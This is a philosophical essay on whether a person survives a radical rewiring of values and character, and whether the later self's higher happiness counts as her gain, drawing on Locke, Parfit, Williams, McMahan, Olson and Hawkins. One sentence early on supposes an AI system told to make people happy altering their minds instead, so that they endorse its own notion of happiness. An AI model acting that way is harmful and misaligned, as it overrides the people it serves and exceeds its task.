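# Personal identity and wellbeing after a mind is rewired

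## The case of the rewired person and the questions it raises

The philosophical literatures on personal identity and wellbeing are mostly separate. Philosophers of personal identity ask, among other things, what it takes for someone to go on existing. Philosophers of wellbeing ask what makes a life go well for the person living it. Ordinary choices don't require anyone to combine the two questions. A woman who wonders whether a new job would make her better off does not doubt that she would be the one doing it. But a rewiring, meaning a change to a brain or mind, by whatever means, that alters its core values, personality or way of feeling, can leave it unclear whether she still exists afterwards and whether the resulting mind's state is happiness at all.

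Suppose Ana can expect 40 more years of life at a wellbeing of 6 a year, 240 in all. Someone offers her a rewiring. The resulting mind would also live for 40 years and would rate them at 9 a year, 360 in all, but it would share few of Ana's values and would not feel as humans do. Would the rewiring be good for Ana? Here, "the earlier self" means Ana before the rewiring, and "the later self" means the mind after it, which may or may not be Ana.

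Ana's gain of 120 is meaningful only if both totals, 240 and 360, belong to one individual and use the same units. The 6 rates a human life on a human scale, while the 9 is the later self's own rating, and philosophers disagree about whether one scale could cover both. The most common view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is that a single account of wellbeing fits every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals. Others want separate theories for humans and non-humans. If they are right, the 6 and the 9 may not be comparable. Even on the common view, someone would need more than the later self's own rating to show that it uses the numbers as Ana does.

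Adding up the years raises a further worry. Suppose a soul waiting to be born can choose between 80 years as a fulfilled human and a life of faint pleasure as an oyster, lasting as long as it likes. If only the duration and intensity of pleasure count, the oyster life is better once it is long enough. Many people say they would still choose the human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not treat this as a refutation, since some people would choose the oyster life if it were long enough. But anyone who turns it down accepts that a worse life can have a higher total, and so cannot settle the matter just by comparing 360 with 240.

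### Two ways for a non-human idea of happiness to come in

The phrase "happy by a non-human standard" covers two very different situations. In the first, nobody touches Ana's brain, and an outside mind judges her life by its own concept of happiness and finds that she scores 9. In the second, her brain changes, and the resulting mind has a new concept of happiness and meets it.

If a strange judge evaluates Ana's life but Ana herself is unchanged, her identity is not in doubt and the verdict gives her little reason to live differently. Aristotle held in *Nicomachean Ethics* that each animal has a pleasure proper to it, and he quoted Heraclitus's remark that donkeys would prefer sweepings to gold. A donkey that rated human lives by their supply of sweepings would be wrong about humans, and Ana would have no reason to start collecting them. But if the rewiring turns Ana into something like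 a donkey, the resulting creature really does enjoy sweepings. The objection that humans do not mean this by happiness is then weak, because the creature may not be human in the relevant sense, and it becomes doubtful whether Ana is the one enjoying them.

Within the human species, however, Aristotle made the good man the measure of what is pleasant. He compared other people's odd tastes to those of a man with a fever, to whom sweet things do not taste as they do to the healthy. If Ana's later self is like the donkey, a different kind of creature with a good of its own, the 9 may be a fair report of how things are going for her. But if she is like the man with the fever, a human in bad condition, the 9 is a symptom of that condition.

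If an AI system told to make people happy altered them instead, it could combine the two situations. The system would choose the target using its own concept of happiness, and the altered people would then agree with it.

### "Good for Ana" and "good"

*The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) opens by defining wellbeing as what is intrinsically good for someone. "Intrinsically" excludes things like money, which are good only for what they bring. The words "for someone" matter more here. A Vermeer painting's serenity is good in its way, but it is not good for the painting. Similarly, if the rewiring ended Ana's existence and put a happier creature in her place, there might be more good in the world, but none of it would be good for Ana. Such value is called impersonal good, to distinguish it from Ana's wellbeing, which is also called her "welfare" or "prudential value".

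G.E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" is a confusion. When I call pleasure good for me, he thought, I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that my getting it is good, and the words "for me" add nothing. If Moore was right, we can ask whether it is good that the later self has its 360, but whether Ana gains is not a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, which seems right, that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, that plain "good" suffices for every value judgment anyone might want to make. One can even drop plain "good" and work with "good for" and reasons for action instead. The dispute continues (Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021 and Eden Lin answered it in 2025), but Ana's case counts against Moore. Someone who learned that a happier stranger would replace her would have learned something about the world's total, but she would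 still want to know what became of her.

Aristotle wrote that no one would choose to have the whole world on condition of first becoming someone else. In *Discourse on metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz imagined a man who could suddenly become king of China, but only if he forgot everything he had been. Leibniz thought this would in practice be the same as if the man ceased to exist and a king of China came into being at that moment in his place, so the man would have no reason to want it. He thought this even though he believed the man's soul would survive the change, since on his view no substance perishes.

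Neither passage settles Ana's case. Leibniz emphasized memory, but the rewiring need not affect Ana's memory. The later self might recall her whole life in detail yet no longer care about any of it. Aristotle thought the thinking part of a man was the man himself, and the later self still thinks, though about different things and for different purposes.

### The same individual, or only a similar one

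"She's not the same person any more" has two meanings, and Ana's friends could intend either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, X and Y are numerically identical if they are one thing rather than two, and qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike. Two copies of a newspaper can be qualitatively identical without being numerically identical. Most people take a woman of 70 to be the same individual as the baby she once was, though she is now very unlike that baby. Everyday talk of identity tends to concern likeness of character, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017).

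The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* illustrates this with a woman named Baffles, who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Asking whether she is still the same person assumes that she still exists and has changed, whereas the question of persistence is whether she still exists. By stipulation, Ana's later self will be very unlike her, but whether the two are numerically identical is still open. Some of the main theories tie a person's survival to inherited memories, beliefs and preferences, while others tie it to the continued life of the same body or organism.

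### What each theory of wellbeing would look for

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Theories based on life satisfaction and on the development of one's nature need separate treatment here because each raises a different problem in Ana's case.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they would want to know whether the later self's 9 stands for something that feels good. This is hard to determine even in humans, who enjoy hamburgers, Shakespeare and water polo without any obvious sensation in common, and it will be harder in a mind that does not feel as humans do.

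Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, whether or not she feels anything when they are. To judge whether Ana gets what she wants, a desire theorist would have to say which desires count: those she has now, those the later self will have, or those she would have if she knew all the facts.

On a life-satisfaction theory, a person's wellbeing depends on how favourably she views her life as a whole. Many psychologists who measure happiness by questionnaire seem to assume something similar, and some philosophers think it is really a desire theory. The later self would presumably rate her life highly, though Ana might give that same life a low rating if she read a description of it beforehand.

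Objective-list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy benefit people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. For Ana, the answer would depend on how many of these goods remain in the life after the rewiring. Critics usually object that such lists are elitist, and a common response is to revise the theory so that the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. This revision is awkward in Ana's case, because a rewiring that removed her liking for her friends would also remove the benefit of their friendship.

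Perfectionists hold that things are good for us because they develop human nature. If seeking knowledge is part of that nature, then knowledge is part of our good. On this view, what is good for the later self depends on what nature it has. Nagel (1970) remarked in *Death* that blindness is no misfortune for a mole. Likewise, a later self with a nature of its own might lack human goods without being worse off, whereas one that is still fundamentally human would be stunted without them.

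Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, attributes the interest in objective lists partly to doubts that a person's good depends on her attitudes. Ana's case shows why someone might have these doubts. If her attitudes determine what is good for her, anyone who can rewrite them can increase her wellbeing without improving anything else in her life.

### Four possible outcomes

Taking the two doubts together, about identity and about happiness, gives four outcomes.

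| | The later self is happy | The later self is not happy |
|---|---|---|
| **The later self is Ana** | Ana may have gained. At stake is how much this happiness counts for someone with her values, and whether happiness is all there is to her wellbeing. | Ana has given up 240 for a state that only passes for happiness. At stake is whether that life still holds anything good for her, or is worse for her than no life. |
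| **The later self is not Ana** | Ana has lost the 240 that she would have had, and someone else has 360. At stake is whether a better world can make up for her loss. | Ana has lost the 240 and no one is happy in her place. At stake is whether the result has value of some other kind, for the new mind, for other people or for no one in particular. |

The outcome in which Ana survives and is happy may still be bad for her, although it looks like the safe one. The best-known reason for thinking so comes from Nagel's essay. He imagined a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, with a custodian to meet his few remaining desires. The man does not mind, but most people would still call his condition a severe misfortune, chiefly for him. Nagel explained this by saying that good and bad fortune belong to a person with a history and possibilities,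 so a description of his state at one moment can leave out the worst of what has happened to him.

He also considered the objection that the intelligent adult has disappeared, leaving no one to pity. He answered that we should consider the person the man was, and could have been by now, rather than the oversized baby. That answer works best if the man and the baby are one individual, and a reader who doubts that they are will think the adult has suffered something closer to death. Nagel's patient also differs from Ana in having lost most of his abilities. Aristotle's remark that no one would choose to live out his life with a child's intellect, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy, concerns a similar loss. Ana's later self may be as clever as she is, or cleverer, and merely strange. Intuitions about people who lose their abilities are firm and widely shared, but they give little guidance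 about someone whose mind changes without such a loss.

The table's distinctions may also be too sharp. Ties of memory, character and intention come in degrees, and a state may resemble happiness in only some respects. In Jeff McMahan's case of the Cure, a treatment saves a patient's life but wipes out memory and character. The case relies on the possibility that someone can survive and yet have only a weak stake in their life afterwards.

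### The order of the questions

Neither identity nor happiness alone settles whether the rewiring is good for Ana. If the later self is Ana, she may still be as badly off as Nagel's patient. Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, would say that even if the later self is not Ana, she can have prudential concern for it, the kind people normally have for their own future, provided that it inherits enough of her psychology. A stranger's happiness does Ana no good, and even her own happiness may be only one part of her wellbeing.

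Bernard Williams faced a similar problem when he asked whether anyone has reason to want to live for ever. According to course notes from Pomona College, he thought an endless life would have to meet two conditions. It must clearly be me who lives on, and the state in which I survive must be adequately related to my present categorical desires, the ones that give me a reason to go on living. Neither condition refers to how pleasant the later state is, so Ana's 360 could be real and still fail both.

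Whoever judges Ana's case should therefore first ask whether she survives, because that decides whose 360 it is. They should then ask how much of the later life counts as a gain for the earlier self, since Ana could survive with ties too weak for much of it to count. The third question is whether the 9 measures happiness. The fourth is whether to use the values Ana holds now or those she would hold afterwards. Most of the theories above leave that choice open, and it can reverse the verdict even when every other fact is held fixed. At each step, patients whose brains have changed provide evidence, but there are also reasons to distrust people's judgments about them. If the later self is neither Ana nor happy, the judge still has to ask whether anything good remains. Some of the answers will probably stay uncertain, and Ana will still have to decide before the operation, with the values she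 has now.

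## Whether the same individual survives the change

Whose 360 it is depends on what Ana is. If she is a chain of memories, intentions and traits, the rewiring may break that chain, but if she is a living animal, surgery that changes her values doesn't end her existence.

Whether Ana counts as the same person also depends on how the surgeons rewire her brain. For example, they might work overnight on her own brain, reconnecting existing tissue and leaving her memories intact.

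### Memory and psychological continuity

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that someone is the same person as whoever had the experiences she can remember. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with the prince's memories, he wrote, everyone would see that the result was the same person as the prince. By this test Ana survives, because the later self remembers being her. But the test gives the wrong answer when someone has forgotten an ordinary experience. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) noted that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had certainly done so.

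Parfit repaired the memory account by counting other psychological links as well and letting them form chains. A direct link holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has an earlier belief, desire or trait. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links over a day as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. On Parfit's Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the past person. He needed the chain because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. He was strongly connected to himself the day before,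 and that self to the one before it, but few direct links ran back to himself twenty years earlier.

Whether Ana survives depends on which psychological links hold across one night. If all links count equally, her thousands of memories probably put her above half. But Parfit did not think memory mattered more than the rest. He wrote that he would prefer amnesia to surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. If links of value and character weigh more than trivial memories, such as those of shirts, Ana may fall below half. Parfit gave no weights, so a judge could learn from his criterion what to measure in Ana's case but not how to settle it.

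The cause of the change may matter too. On a narrow version of the criterion, a radical and unwanted change of character breaks continuity if it comes from tampering with the brain, but not if it comes from age or experience. Even this version leaves Ana's case open, because Parfit counted some deliberate changes of character as normal, and Ana might agree to hers. He preferred wider versions, on which continuity can have an unusual cause. He argued by analogy that artificial eyes that gave a blind person the right visual experiences would be just as good as seeing, whether or not we call it seeing.

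Theories of this type usually also accept what DeGrazia (2003), in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, called person essentialism, the view that none of us could exist without being a person. A person here is a being with the capacity for complex forms of consciousness, such as awareness of itself over time and the ability to plan. A later self that planned and reflected in some alien way would still qualify. If the rewiring left only steady pleasure, with no sense of past or future, Ana would no longer exist, and neither, it seems, would the contented patient in Nagel's example. DeGrazia found this view hard to believe. Newborns lack these capacities, so the doctrine implies that none of us was ever a newborn. People can also imagine becoming profoundly demented, and fear it as something that would happen to them.

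### The animal and the embodied mind

Animalists avoid the newborn problem by holding that each of us is a living human animal that was once a fetus and may one day be senile. Eric Olson, who has worked out the view most fully, holds that someone survives if and only if purely animal functions such as metabolism, breathing and circulation continue. Ana's operation does not interrupt these functions, so she survives it. But she would also survive in a permanent vegetative state, so being told by an animalist that she will survive should give her very little reassurance.

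The usual objection to Olson's view involves a transplant. Surgeons move your cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought, into another head and leave behind a body that still breathes. Most people think you go with the cerebrum, but Olson has to say that you stay behind. In *The Survival of the Sentient*, Unger (2000) sharpened the objection with a different case. Suppose your cerebrum dies, and surgeons later put a different but exactly similar one into your living body. Would you, for purely selfish reasons, accept significant pain now to spare the resulting person torture? Unger thought you would not, and concluded that you do not believe you are whatever being continues your animal life.

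If Ana faced a similar choice, between considerable pain before the rewiring and far worse pain for the later self, she would presumably take the early pain, which is some evidence that she expects to survive. But Unger's test shows only what people believe, and it assumes that selfish concern follows identity. DeGrazia, who favours the biological view, objected that we identify so strongly with our mental lives that psychological theorists mistake this identification for identity itself.

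Jeff McMahan's embodied mind account is a compromise. He holds that we are minds, not souls or whole organisms, and that a mind lasts as long as enough of the same brain keeps working to produce consciousness, provided that it does not split in two. The brain need not keep producing the same thoughts. Otsuka (2017), in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, borrowed Unger's distinction between our distinctive psychology, which consists of our memories, intentions and peculiar traits, and our core psychology, which is little more than the capacity for experience and very simple reasoning. On McMahan's account, only the core has to last. Ana's brain is still there in the morning and still produces consciousness, so she survives, and she would survive even if the surgeons had wiped her memory as well.

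DeGrazia thought this the most attractive psychological theory available but rejected it because McMahan cannot say what sort of thing a mind is. It cannot be a soul, since McMahan argues against souls. It cannot be the brain, because a brain can still exist in a corpse. If it is the *functioning* brain, Ana's skull seems to contain two things, a brain and a functioning brain, where we would expect one. The objection is serious for metaphysicians but does little to change the verdict on Ana, because an animalist and McMahan can disagree about what she is and still agree that she is the one who wakes up.

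### Williams's two descriptions

So Ana survives on two accounts whatever happens to her character, while on Parfit's criterion she might not. Intuition does not settle which account is right. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) described one operation in two ways and found both descriptions convincing, though they led to opposite conclusions.

In the first description, a machine swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B. Beforehand they learn that one of the resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and each says, on selfish grounds, who should get which. A asks that the money go to the person with B's body, and B asks that it go to the person with A's. The experimenter follows B's wishes. The person with B's body, now being tortured, remembers making A's choice and protests that he made it to avoid this. The person with A's body remembers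 making B's choice and congratulates himself on it. It is natural to conclude that A and B have swapped bodies, and that a person goes where his memories and character go.

The second description hardly mentions B. Someone who has you in his power announces that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds, one at a time, that by then you will have forgotten the announcement, that you will remember nothing of your life, that you will have false memories instead, and that he will copy these from the brain of another living person. None of this comforts you. You could go mad and still be in pain, and the prospect of madness makes things worse. Yet he is describing half of the exchange that had looked harmless.

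To find where the fear ought to stop, Williams set out six cases. In each, torture follows for whoever has A's body.

1. A loses all his memories.
2. He loses his memories and his character changes.
3. His character changes and he acquires fictitious memories.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, by a method that leaves B as he was.
6. The same happens to A, and B receives A's character and memories.

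A plainly has reason to fear the pain in case 1, and Williams could find no later step that removes the reason. The same things happen to A's body and brain in cases 5 and 6, which differ only in what happens to B. Anyone who says A has left his body by case 6 must therefore say he had already left it in case 5, when there was no other body he could have moved to, and must then explain at which earlier step he ceased to exist.

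Williams considered the reply that some of these are borderline cases. He objected that I have no way to expect pain when there is no fact about whether it will be mine. If I know that one of five people will be hurt, I can be half afraid, because either it will be me or it won't. He thought it still worse to settle the matter by convention. Lawyers may have to decide who owns property that has changed in strange ways, but a similar decision about A's identity could not give him a reason to stop being afraid. Williams ended by advising A, with open misgivings, to assume that he stays with his body.

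Ana's operation is milder than case 2, since she keeps her memories. If it is reasonable to fear pain that would follow the changes in case 2, she has reason to dread any pain that the later self will feel. The simplest explanation is that the pain will be hers, but it is not the only one. Otsuka thinks you could reasonably dread the pain of two people you would divide into, even though you would be neither of them.

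The argument is also much weaker for happiness than for pain. Williams chose torture because physical pain is "absolutely minimally dependent on character or belief". He contrasted it with a fear of heights. If I know I will have lost that fear before I am on the mountain, I have no reason, or not the same reason, to dread being there. The later self's wellbeing of 9 a year presumably depends entirely on its character. Ana could therefore be right to fear the later self's toothaches and still have no reason to look forward to its happiness.

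### The further fact and the Combined Spectrum

Williams's demand for a yes-or-no answer is easiest to meet if identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity. The usual candidate is a soul, or what Parfit called a Cartesian ego. On this view Ana either will or will not be there in the morning, but she could not learn which from any record of the operation. Her soul might remain even if her mind changed completely, as Leibniz thought the soul of his king of China would. Or a new soul could replace hers tonight and inherit all her memories, leaving no trace of the exchange.

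Parfit allowed that such a view might have been true. We might have found, for instance, that some brain injuries left a person's psychology essentially whole while others produced a completely new person, with nothing in between. Instead, we have good evidence that the brain carries psychological continuity and that the psychological links can weaken by any amount.

Parfit's main argument against a sharp line uses three imaginary series of operations. In the first, the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon has many switches, each of which replaces a few of Parfit's memories and traits with Napoleon's. No single switch seems enough to end his existence, so one could say that he survives them all and merely ends up deluded. In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace a growing share of his cells with exact duplicates, and again one could say that he survives throughout.

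Parfit's Combined Spectrum varies physical and psychological connections together. At the near end, scientists do nothing. A little further along, they replace a few of his cells, so that the person who wakes has some apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and, unlike Parfit, enjoys acting. Near the far end, only a few of his cells and habits remain. At the far end, the scientists destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo at the age of 30 from new matter. Nobody can say that Parfit survives as this replica, so in this spectrum the answer to whether he survives cannot be yes in every case.

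That leaves two options. One is that there is a sharp line, where a few more cells and one more small change of character make the difference between Parfit's survival and his death. No experiment could find this line. Some patient in the series would be the first to deny being Parfit, but that wouldn't locate the line, because patients in this position have no special authority about who they are. The other option, which Parfit took, is that in the middle of the series, whether the patient is Parfit is an empty question. On this view, someone who knows which cells and which psychological links remain knows everything there is to know, and "it is Parfit" and "it is someone rather like Parfit" describe the same outcome.

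Defenders of a sharp line can reply that we often cannot know where a line falls, and Parfit conceded that their view is coherent. Someone who believes in souls can say what the line consists in, but without souls it is hard to see why one cell would matter so much. We could instead stipulate a line, as we might decide that ten grains of sand make a heap and nine do not. But an arbitrary line cannot make one outcome as good as ordinary survival and the next as bad as death. Parfit's view still faces Williams's complaint that Ana cannot imagine experiencing a morning that is neither hers nor not hers. Parfit admitted that his view was hard to believe, and part of his response was that identity is not what matters in survival.

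His argument seems to me to rule out a sharp line between surviving and not surviving, at least for anyone who does not believe in souls. It applies to McMahan as much as to Locke, since "enough of the same brain" also comes in degrees. But it does not make every case unclear. Ana's overnight operation leaves her cells in place, which puts it on the Psychological Spectrum, so both an animalist and McMahan can still say with confidence that she survives.

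### Slow rewiring and sudden rewiring

People often feel that a slow change would be safer, and on Parfit's criterion they are right. Suppose a deeper treatment, one that also reaches Ana's memories, removes 1 per cent of her remaining psychological links every day. Each day she keeps 99 per cent of the previous day's links, far more than the half that Parfit required. After a year she has only about 2.5 per cent of her original links, but the chain has never broken, so she has survived. If surgeons had made all the changes in one night, she would not have survived, even though the resulting mind would be the same as after the slow treatment.

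For an animalist, the pace of the change doesn't matter as long as the body keeps itself alive. McMahan thinks pace is crucial if the surgeons replace tissue, but irrelevant if they only reconnect existing tissue. He accepts that a mind can outlast its original cells if new cells are only a small fraction of the total at any given time. If a virus destroyed three-quarters of the relevant cells, a patient might live on with the rest, mildly demented. Oddly, a treatment that quickly regrew the missing cells could then count as replacing her rather than curing her.

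Unger went further in the other direction. He imagined a dog, Oscar, whose neurons are replaced one by one with inorganic parts over a year, with hardly any effect on his thought and feeling from day to day. Oscar then receives an inorganic body too. Unger held that the result is still Oscar, though no longer biologically alive. An animalist has to deny that it is Oscar. Someone who believes identity depends on a further fact, such as a soul, has no reason to prefer gradual replacement to sudden replacement, or the reverse, since nobody knows what would make a soul leave.

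A slow schedule may therefore ensure that Ana survives, but it does not make the final state any less foreign to her. If someone persuaded her to accept the treatment by saying she would never notice a difference from one day to the next, that would be true but would leave out most of what she needed to know.

### Whether a human can become a non-human mind

Some things survive enormous changes and others do not. In Parfit's examples, a butterfly is the same organism as the caterpillar it used to be, but a self-portrait no longer exists once the artist repaints it as a portrait of his father. Whether Ana is more like the caterpillar or the painting depends on what kind of thing she fundamentally is. If she is an animal, having a strange mind is only a condition the animal is in. If she is an embodied mind, any consciousness that her brain goes on producing is hers. Person essentialism requires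 the later self to be a person, but not a human one. None of these accounts makes a human way of thinking or feeling essential to her, so all of them allow a human to become a non-human mind.

Otsuka distinguishes being replaced by someone else from *becoming* someone else, as one amoeba becomes two. This distinction applies even if Ana must cease to exist. A copy built from new matter would merely replace her, but a later self that inherited her working brain might be someone she had become. Otsuka thinks that becoming another person can justify anticipating that person's experiences, though he argues for this from cases of division, not cases like Ana's.

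Nick Bostrom's essay *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) is the best-known argument that becoming posthuman could be good for the person who does so. By a posthuman he means a being with at least one central capacity, such as health, cognition or emotion, far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. Bostrom saw that the benefit would be doubtful if the original person did not survive, so he listed conditions that would favour survival. The change should add capacities without removing old ones, and it should be gradual and freely chosen at each step. The person should keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the change should fit into her life story.

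Nicholas Agar replied in *Humanity's End* (2010) that radical enhancement would cut people off from experiences and ways of living that they rightly value as humans, even if posthumans rightly value other things. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he argued that it also threatens identity, because people stay attached to their past partly by recalling it and caring about it, and a being with vastly greater powers might find little in its human years worth recalling.

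Bostrom's title invites a comparison with growing up, which is fair up to a point. Adults lose interest in most of what they loved at six, and few of us think that the child was wronged or destroyed. But the comparison is less useful for Ana's case, because her rewiring happens overnight and replaces her basic desires, so it fails at least two of Bostrom's own conditions. Agar's argument fits her case better, although most of it concerns what she would lose and not whether she would still exist. Someone could accept everything he says about human values and still agree with McMahan that Ana survives their loss.

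### The verdicts side by side

The verdicts in the table are for the operation on Ana's own brain that leaves her memories intact.

| Account | What survival requires | Overnight rewiring | The same rewiring over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Locke) | The later self remembers the earlier self's experiences | Ana survives | Ana survives, while the memories last |
| Psychological continuity (Parfit) | An unbroken chain of strong day-to-day links | Unclear: depends on how much values and character weigh against memory | Ana survives |
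| Person essentialism (a condition that most psychological theorists add) | The later self can plan and is aware of itself over time | Ana may survive if the later self is a person, and does not if it is not | The same |
| Animalism (Olson) | The animal's life functions continue | Ana survives | Ana survives |
| Embodied mind (McMahan) | Enough of the same brain goes on supporting consciousness | Ana survives | Ana survives |
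| Further fact | The same soul or ego persists, or some other fact beyond the continuities holds | There is an answer, but no one could find it out | The same |

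## How much of the later life counts as a gain for the earlier person

Ana survives on most of these accounts, but her survival alone doesn't show that all of the later self's 360 is a gain for her. It does on the traditional view of self-interest, which holds that people have a special reason to care about their own future because it will be theirs, and that a future can't be partly someone's own. So if Ana is the one who wakes up, the whole gain of 120 is hers. The slow treatment that left her with 2.5 per cent of her original psychological links would then be as good for her as one that left every link in place, provided the later years were equally happy. Parfit thought this view was mistaken about what makes survival worth wanting.

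### Why survival may not be what matters

Parfit's argument depends on an imaginary operation, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023). A man is dying of injuries to his body. His two identical brothers have living bodies but no longer have cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon transplants one of the man's hemispheres into each brother's head. People can live with a single hemisphere, so if the surgeon had transplanted one and destroyed the other, the man would have survived in the recipient's body. When both transplants succeed, there are two people, each related to him as closely as a lone survivor would have been, and he can't be both of them. Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist but keeps most of what mattered to him in continuing to exist, since what happens to him is very much like surviving twice.

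If Parfit was right, prudential concern rests on the relations that usually make up identity, and it can be reasonable even where identity fails. Parfit took these relations to be psychological connectedness and continuity, which, unlike identity, come in degrees. *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem* (Labukt 2025) describes the proposal that self-interested concern should be proportional to the psychological connections. On this proposal, a person of 20 should care much less about being well off at 80 than at 21, though she will exist at both ages.

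McMahan accepts that concern comes in degrees but disagrees with Parfit about what justifies it. He thinks two mental states are connected only if both are states of the same working brain tissue. If someone painlessly destroyed his body and made a perfect replica, Parfit would call this as good as ordinary survival, while McMahan would see no self-interested reason to care what happened to the replica. Ana keeps her own brain, so this dispute doesn't affect her. But it might matter to her case that McMahan, unlike Parfit, thinks a brain's continuing capacity for consciousness can justify a minimal concern even after every memory, belief and desire has gone.

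### Time-relative interests and the break-even sum

McMahan calls a person's present stake in a future good her time-relative interest in it. Its strength depends on how large the good will be and on how strong the ties are between the person now and herself when she receives it. He treats the strength of the ties as a multiplier, which is 1 at its maximum and a fraction when the ties are weaker.

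If we call the multiplier *t* and assume for now that Ana's unaltered life counts in full, the rewiring is a gain for her only if 360*t* is greater than 240, which means that *t* must be greater than 2/3. At 0.8, the later life is worth 288 to her now, so she gains 48. At 0.5, it is worth 180, so she would lose 60 by accepting, even if she survived and the later self was as happy as the surgeons promised.

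In McMahan's case of the Cure, you are 20 and have a disease that causes no pain or disability but will kill you within five years. A treatment would save you, but it would also cause total amnesia and a radical change of personality. Afterwards you could expect about 60 happy years, guided by desires and values profoundly unlike your present ones. McMahan stipulates that those years alone would be better than your entire life without the treatment. He still expects most people to doubt the wisdom of taking it and many to be deeply opposed. He thinks this is because the later life would be too much like someone else's.

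If all the years are equally good, the Cure is a gain when 60*t* is greater than 5, or *t* is greater than 1/12. Someone who refuses it on these grounds must therefore think that total amnesia and a new character reduce her stake by more than nine-tenths. Ana has reason to refuse at any *t* below 2/3, because she has 40 good years to lose and the patient has only five. The threshold also depends on how good the unaltered life would be. If Ana's were worth only 2 a year, or 80 in all, she would gain at any *t* above 2/9.

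McMahan's other main support for the discount comes from beliefs about death. Most people think it is worse to die at 30 than at three months, even though the earlier death usually prevents more good life. The discount explains why, since a baby has hardly any psychological ties to the adult it would have become. But McKerlie (2005), reviewing McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*, suggests that we may instead believe that a baby isn't yet the kind of being whose loss can be tragic, however much it loses. If that is the reason, beliefs about infants don't support discounting the future of an adult like Ana.

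McKerlie also asks why psychological ties should matter so much to McMahan. Parfit had an answer because he thought identity consisted in those ties, but McMahan doesn't think so. His case for the discount therefore rests on people's reactions to examples, especially the Cure, so a reader who would gladly take the treatment has little reason to accept the discount.

The discount may also seem to count against growing up or becoming a better person, since both break ties with the past. McMahan replied that people usually improve by trying to, and that fulfilling a wish to change strongly ties the earlier self to the later one. By this reasoning, Ana's *t* would be higher if she had wanted the rewiring for years than if someone had forced it on her, even if the resulting mind was the same. But McMahan did not think it obvious that a person would have a time-relative interest in taking a therapy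 that could suddenly make her like a god.

The sum for Ana is biased towards refusal because it counts her unaltered life in full, even though she would also drift away from her present self over 40 ordinary years. If her ties to that life averaged 3/4, it would be worth 180 to her now, and the rewiring would be a gain at any *t* above 1/2. This correction hardly affects the Cure, where the unaltered life lasts only five years. The sum also applies a single *t* to the whole later life, but the later self will go on changing, so its last decade should count for less than its first. And nobody has a method for measuring *t*. Ana would keep her memories but lose her values, and McMahan is no more exact than Parfit about how to weigh one against the other.

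Labukt's own argument would change the sum much more. He argues that if you should have no self-interested concern for a replica made suddenly from new matter, you should have little for your future body once ordinary metabolism has slowly replaced its matter. Your concern for your future self would then weaken significantly within months and become negligible within years. He claims only that this is a serious possibility. If it is true, Ana now has almost no self-interested reason to care about most of the 240 or most of the 360, and she should choose mainly by how the first few months would go.

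### Sharon and Chloe

Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, doubts that people's reluctance to take the Cure has the significance McMahan gives it. She favours what she calls the future-based reasons view, on which a person has most prudential reason to choose whichever future holds the greatest net welfare for her. What is good for her in that future depends on what she and the world will be like then, whatever she wants now or wanted in the past. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can accept this framework, but desire theorists and those who think the overall shape of a life adds to its value can't. The view implies that the patient should take the Cure, because the life that follows is well worth living, and that Ana should accept the rewiring, provided that she survives and the 360 accurately measures her welfare.

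Hawkins illustrates a good radical change with Sharon, a gifted painter who has recurrent major depression. During an episode she can't paint or do much else, and her relationships suffer. Sharon has come to see depression as something she must endure to be creative. She is even somewhat proud of it, and she thinks other people's lives lack depth. A medication would end the depressions, but it would also subtly alter her personality, and she would give up her career as an artist. She would find other work that fulfilled her as much as art does now, achieve more in it and form lasting relationships. She would later consider the change an excellent choice. Sharon wants none of this now, but Hawkins thinks the medication would be good for her and suspects that most readers will agree.

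Chloe's life is going fairly well, though her values and personality sometimes get in the way of her goals. A scientist offers her "the magnificent alteration", which would wipe her mind of beliefs, memories and values, and set traits such as extroversion at the levels that most often lead to happiness. Her old life would no longer suit her, but her new one would go far better than any life she could have without the alteration. Chloe is appalled, and Hawkins shares the common intuition that this couldn't be the best choice for her. Yet someone who ranks futures only by the welfare they contain has to recommend the alteration to Chloe for the same reason they would recommend the medication to Sharon.

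Many philosophers would say that Chloe no longer exists and so doesn't benefit. Hawkins replies that this follows only if we are essentially persons. She rejects that view because, like Williams, she thinks you could sensibly fear being tortured after your mind was erased. If Hawkins is right, Chloe survives the alteration, and numerical identity can't explain what is wrong with it.

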